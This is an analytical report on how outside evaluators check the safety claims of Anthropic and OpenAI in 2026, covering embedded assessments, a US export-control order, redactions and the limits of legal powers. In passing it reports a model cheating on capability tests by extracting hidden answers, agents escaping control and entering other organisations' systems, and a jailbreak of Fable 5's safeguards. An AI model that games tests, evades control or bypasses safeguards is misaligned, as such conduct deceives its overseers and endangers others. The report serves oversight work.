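Employees who warn the public through a journalist can't show readers the test results behind their fears, but outside evaluators can examine such results and publish their conclusions under their own names. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised "employee-like access". Anthropic had an evaluator working inside the company by mid-October, while OpenAI announced a narrower programme in November.

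### Who can test each assertion

A developer that withholds a model usually makes four claims about it, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Assertion | Who outside can check it | Access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is as capable as stated | AISI, CAISI, METR, selected partners | Use of the model, sometimes without safeguards | Governments and METR's funders |
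| Nobody can steal the weights | No evaluator with this as its announced task | – | – |
| The model behaves acceptably in internal use | METR at Anthropic, METR and Apollo Research at OpenAI | Internal models, records and some staff | For METR, its own funders |
| The company has reported its incidents | State investigators, and evaluators in part | Subpoenas, or records the company shares | Taxpayers and METR's funders |

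METR does much of this work. It says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access and tokens. In August, METR announced funding commitments of about $71 million.

Claims about capability are the easiest to test, because an evaluator can run the model, but the results may still be unclear. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success, and considered neither figure robust.

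OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

None of the evaluators discussed here has announced plans to test whether someone could steal a model's weights. The results of such a test are hard to publish, because a report on a weakness helps thieves until the company fixes it. Evaluators with deep access can also become targets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

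Evaluators have to start work long before a model's release to judge its conduct in internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether a company's monitors cover everything its agents do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to examine these issues from inside the companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It was a pilot covering one month, and the attack came four months later.

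An evaluator can count only the incidents a company has noticed and recorded. California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times came from an official investigation. Evaluators who work by agreement with a company have no comparable power to demand answers.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic's statement that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included its own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. This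 also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5.

According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the government's concern was linked to a report by Amazon, whose researchers claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify exploitable flaws. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Programmers do this routinely, but an attacker can use the same answer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

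The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", according to Riegler and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's own statement and one other source for the phrase. The approval came with conditions on detecting security risks, working on common standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time.

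CAISI's verdict covered whether users could get forbidden help from the models despite the safeguards. It did not establish that the weights were safe from theft or that the models behaved well during Anthropic's own work. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 was among the models that had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

The verdict also doesn't show whether the order was justified. If CAISI tested the safeguards with the new filter in place, its praise doesn't show how strong they were on 12 June. If it tested the original safeguards, the order looks like an overreaction. Outsiders would know which version CAISI tested if its test method were published.

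The June order shows that a government can stop the sale of a model almost immediately without publishing its evidence. This makes government a powerful check on developers, but not necessarily an impartial one. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply-chain risk", which the company called retaliation for refusing to relax limits on military uses. A judge had blocked parts of that designation in March. These accounts contain no evidence that the dispute influenced the order, but a public explanation would have made that easier to rule out.

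Riegler and colleagues argue that the whole dispute was about measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much the bypass added to what other public models could do. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its Project Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover and turn into an attack. A finding scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expertise. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, Amazon's finding might have scored 0. A common scale would help, but a company shouldn't be the only one to decide the scores for its own products.

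The order also affected other developers. After conversations with officials, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government see some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This could give CAISI time to test a model before a dispute begins, if the developer agrees.

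### Written commitments and later conduct

Anthropic weakened a major written commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

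The company's conduct was in some ways better than its new policy suggested. In August it paused some higher-risk training and halted outside cyber evaluations, although rivals were close behind. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days in September, then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions delayed work and probably reduced sales, so the companies do sometimes act on their warnings. But they chose when to stop and resume, and outsiders could not have held either company to a standard for restarting.

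Anthropic's August risk report is a better test of whether a company's public statements match what it believes. The Responsible Scaling Policy includes an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

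The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most for judging whether Anthropic was near its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

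A longer METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the following months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the study's main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the study and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold.

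With an estimate this uncertain, a company and an evaluator can honestly disagree about whether the company has crossed a threshold. A commitment would be easier to enforce if the policy specified who makes the estimate and what happens when the range includes the threshold. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy.

Anthropic's response to criticism from METR also counts in its favour. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which suggests it was not seeking only favourable reviews.

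### The evaluators inside the companies

METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says six people are involved. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

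Only METR gets these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and says Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks:

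- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, if they agree on a scope, assess its monitors.
- Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

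These are sensible questions, but the evaluators have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

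*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff will be able to study at least one internal-only model and read its raw chain of thought, but the agreement forbids them to publish results about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will learn only about models it can already use. The publication ban removes most of the assessment's public value for withheld models, since the committee could learn that an unreleased model deceives its testers without the public finding out.

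In contrast, METR's November study publicly described models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Employees using the most capable one estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. These self-estimates are weak evidence of the model's real effect, but outsiders would otherwise have known little about these models.

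More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had already proposed standards for such arrangements in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares four of their five conditions with the two programmes.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment |
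| Several evaluators with different expertise | Three named, but only METR has wide access | Four, each with a separate task |
| Public findings, with redactions limited to critical interests | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Access equal to that of senior staff | Roughly that of the risk-assessment teams | Agreed models and records, approved employees |

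The fifth condition is protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR's funding makes it fairly secure, but OpenAI's own employees may feel less protected. OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the stated reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration. The firings may have been justified, but they could still make other employees reluctant to speak to evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

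Evaluators have some protection against being used for show. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

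Redactions still seriously limit what outsiders can check, even under Anthropic's more generous terms. METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative from the November study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. His argument is plausible, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers of the study now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has no product to sell, but they still can't see the redacted evidence.

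There are also few evaluators. METR's study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both may be right, because a small team can find serious problems but can't show that there are no others.

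By early December, METR was inside Anthropic, and Transluce was due to begin its six weeks at OpenAI. Apollo Research plans to spend four months at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo had given no start date, so its work will probably run until at least the middle of March. None of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job, so they may not show whether the company keeps to the stricter requirements it has adopted since July.

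### Incentives to release, withhold and stay silent

Developers have reasons to release a model because of revenue and competition, and a stock market listing adds to the pressure. Anthropic was preparing its listing while METR gathered data for the November study. Investors could take the study's result as a sign that Anthropic's products were improving twice as fast, even if regulators saw it as a warning.

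Companies have other incentives to withhold a model. A company can gain a reputation for power and restraint, and can charge high prices to the few customers it admits, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also avoids some liability for what customers might do with the model. But it can still be sued if a model it keeps internal does harm. California is suing OpenAI over an attack carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

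When something goes wrong, the company must also decide whether to report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident costs $10 million in lost business and legal trouble, while being caught hiding it costs $50 million. A company that cares only about money will stay silent if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 20%. Doubling the cost of being caught lowers that threshold to 10%, and outside access makes discovery more likely. Companies have other reasons to be honest, but a system of checks shouldn't depend on those reasons.

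Evaluators have incentives too, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may examine them, and an evaluator that loses access also loses much of its influence. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still do excellent work at OpenAI, but the possible acquisition means its assessment will carry less weight than METR's. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned in the comments collected by the Science Media Centre that companies could use third-party evaluation to capture regulation for their own benefit.

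### What the law can compel

If a company refuses to cooperate, an evaluator can leave or complain, but only an authority with legal powers can force the company to comply. The European Union has some of the strongest such powers on paper. Since August 2026, as Riegler and colleagues explain, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The power to restrict availability is a serious threat to a product like Fable 5, but a much weaker one to a model that nobody outside the company can buy. For such a model, the power to demand information would matter more.

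American checks are slower or weaker. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, too late for the models that companies are withholding now. At the current pace, a model from late 2026 will be obsolete by then, although an auditor could still examine whether the company had kept its promises. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers some protection in lawsuits if they volunteered for certification by approved private bodies. That would encourage careful companies to accept an audit, but it wouldn't force reluctant ones to.

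In the White House accord of September, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and cannot compel them to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the company's four agreements as support for that commitment, and thezvi thinks they plausibly satisfy it, though they fall short of Altman's own promise. A pledge that a company can keep with six weeks of limited access is a low standard, but it may still be useful if the public can see the terms and compare companies.

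In June, the US government used export controls to shut down two models within days of a complaint. There was no published standard for shutting them down or for letting them return. A company can therefore go months with almost no compulsory inspection and then face a sudden ban, and the public gets no reliable account of the risk from either.

### Evidence that would make an assurance testable

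Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's safety claims one by one and try to verify or falsify each. This works only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong. For a withheld model, a developer could provide:

1. **An incident log** giving the dates when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told those affected, with the number of test runs so that outsiders can calculate a rate.
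2. **Criteria for ending a restriction or pause**, published before the company decides to end it, and the name of an outsider who will confirm that it has met them.
3. **The conditions of each test**, including the version of the model and whether its safeguards and monitors were on.
4. **The full range of an estimate** wherever a policy threshold depends on it, and a rule for what happens when the range includes the threshold.
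5. **The result of an outside attempt to steal the weights**, published once the company has repaired the weaknesses.
6. **A list of the evaluators' refused requests**, and their right to publish conclusions about internal-only models even if the supporting evidence stays secret.
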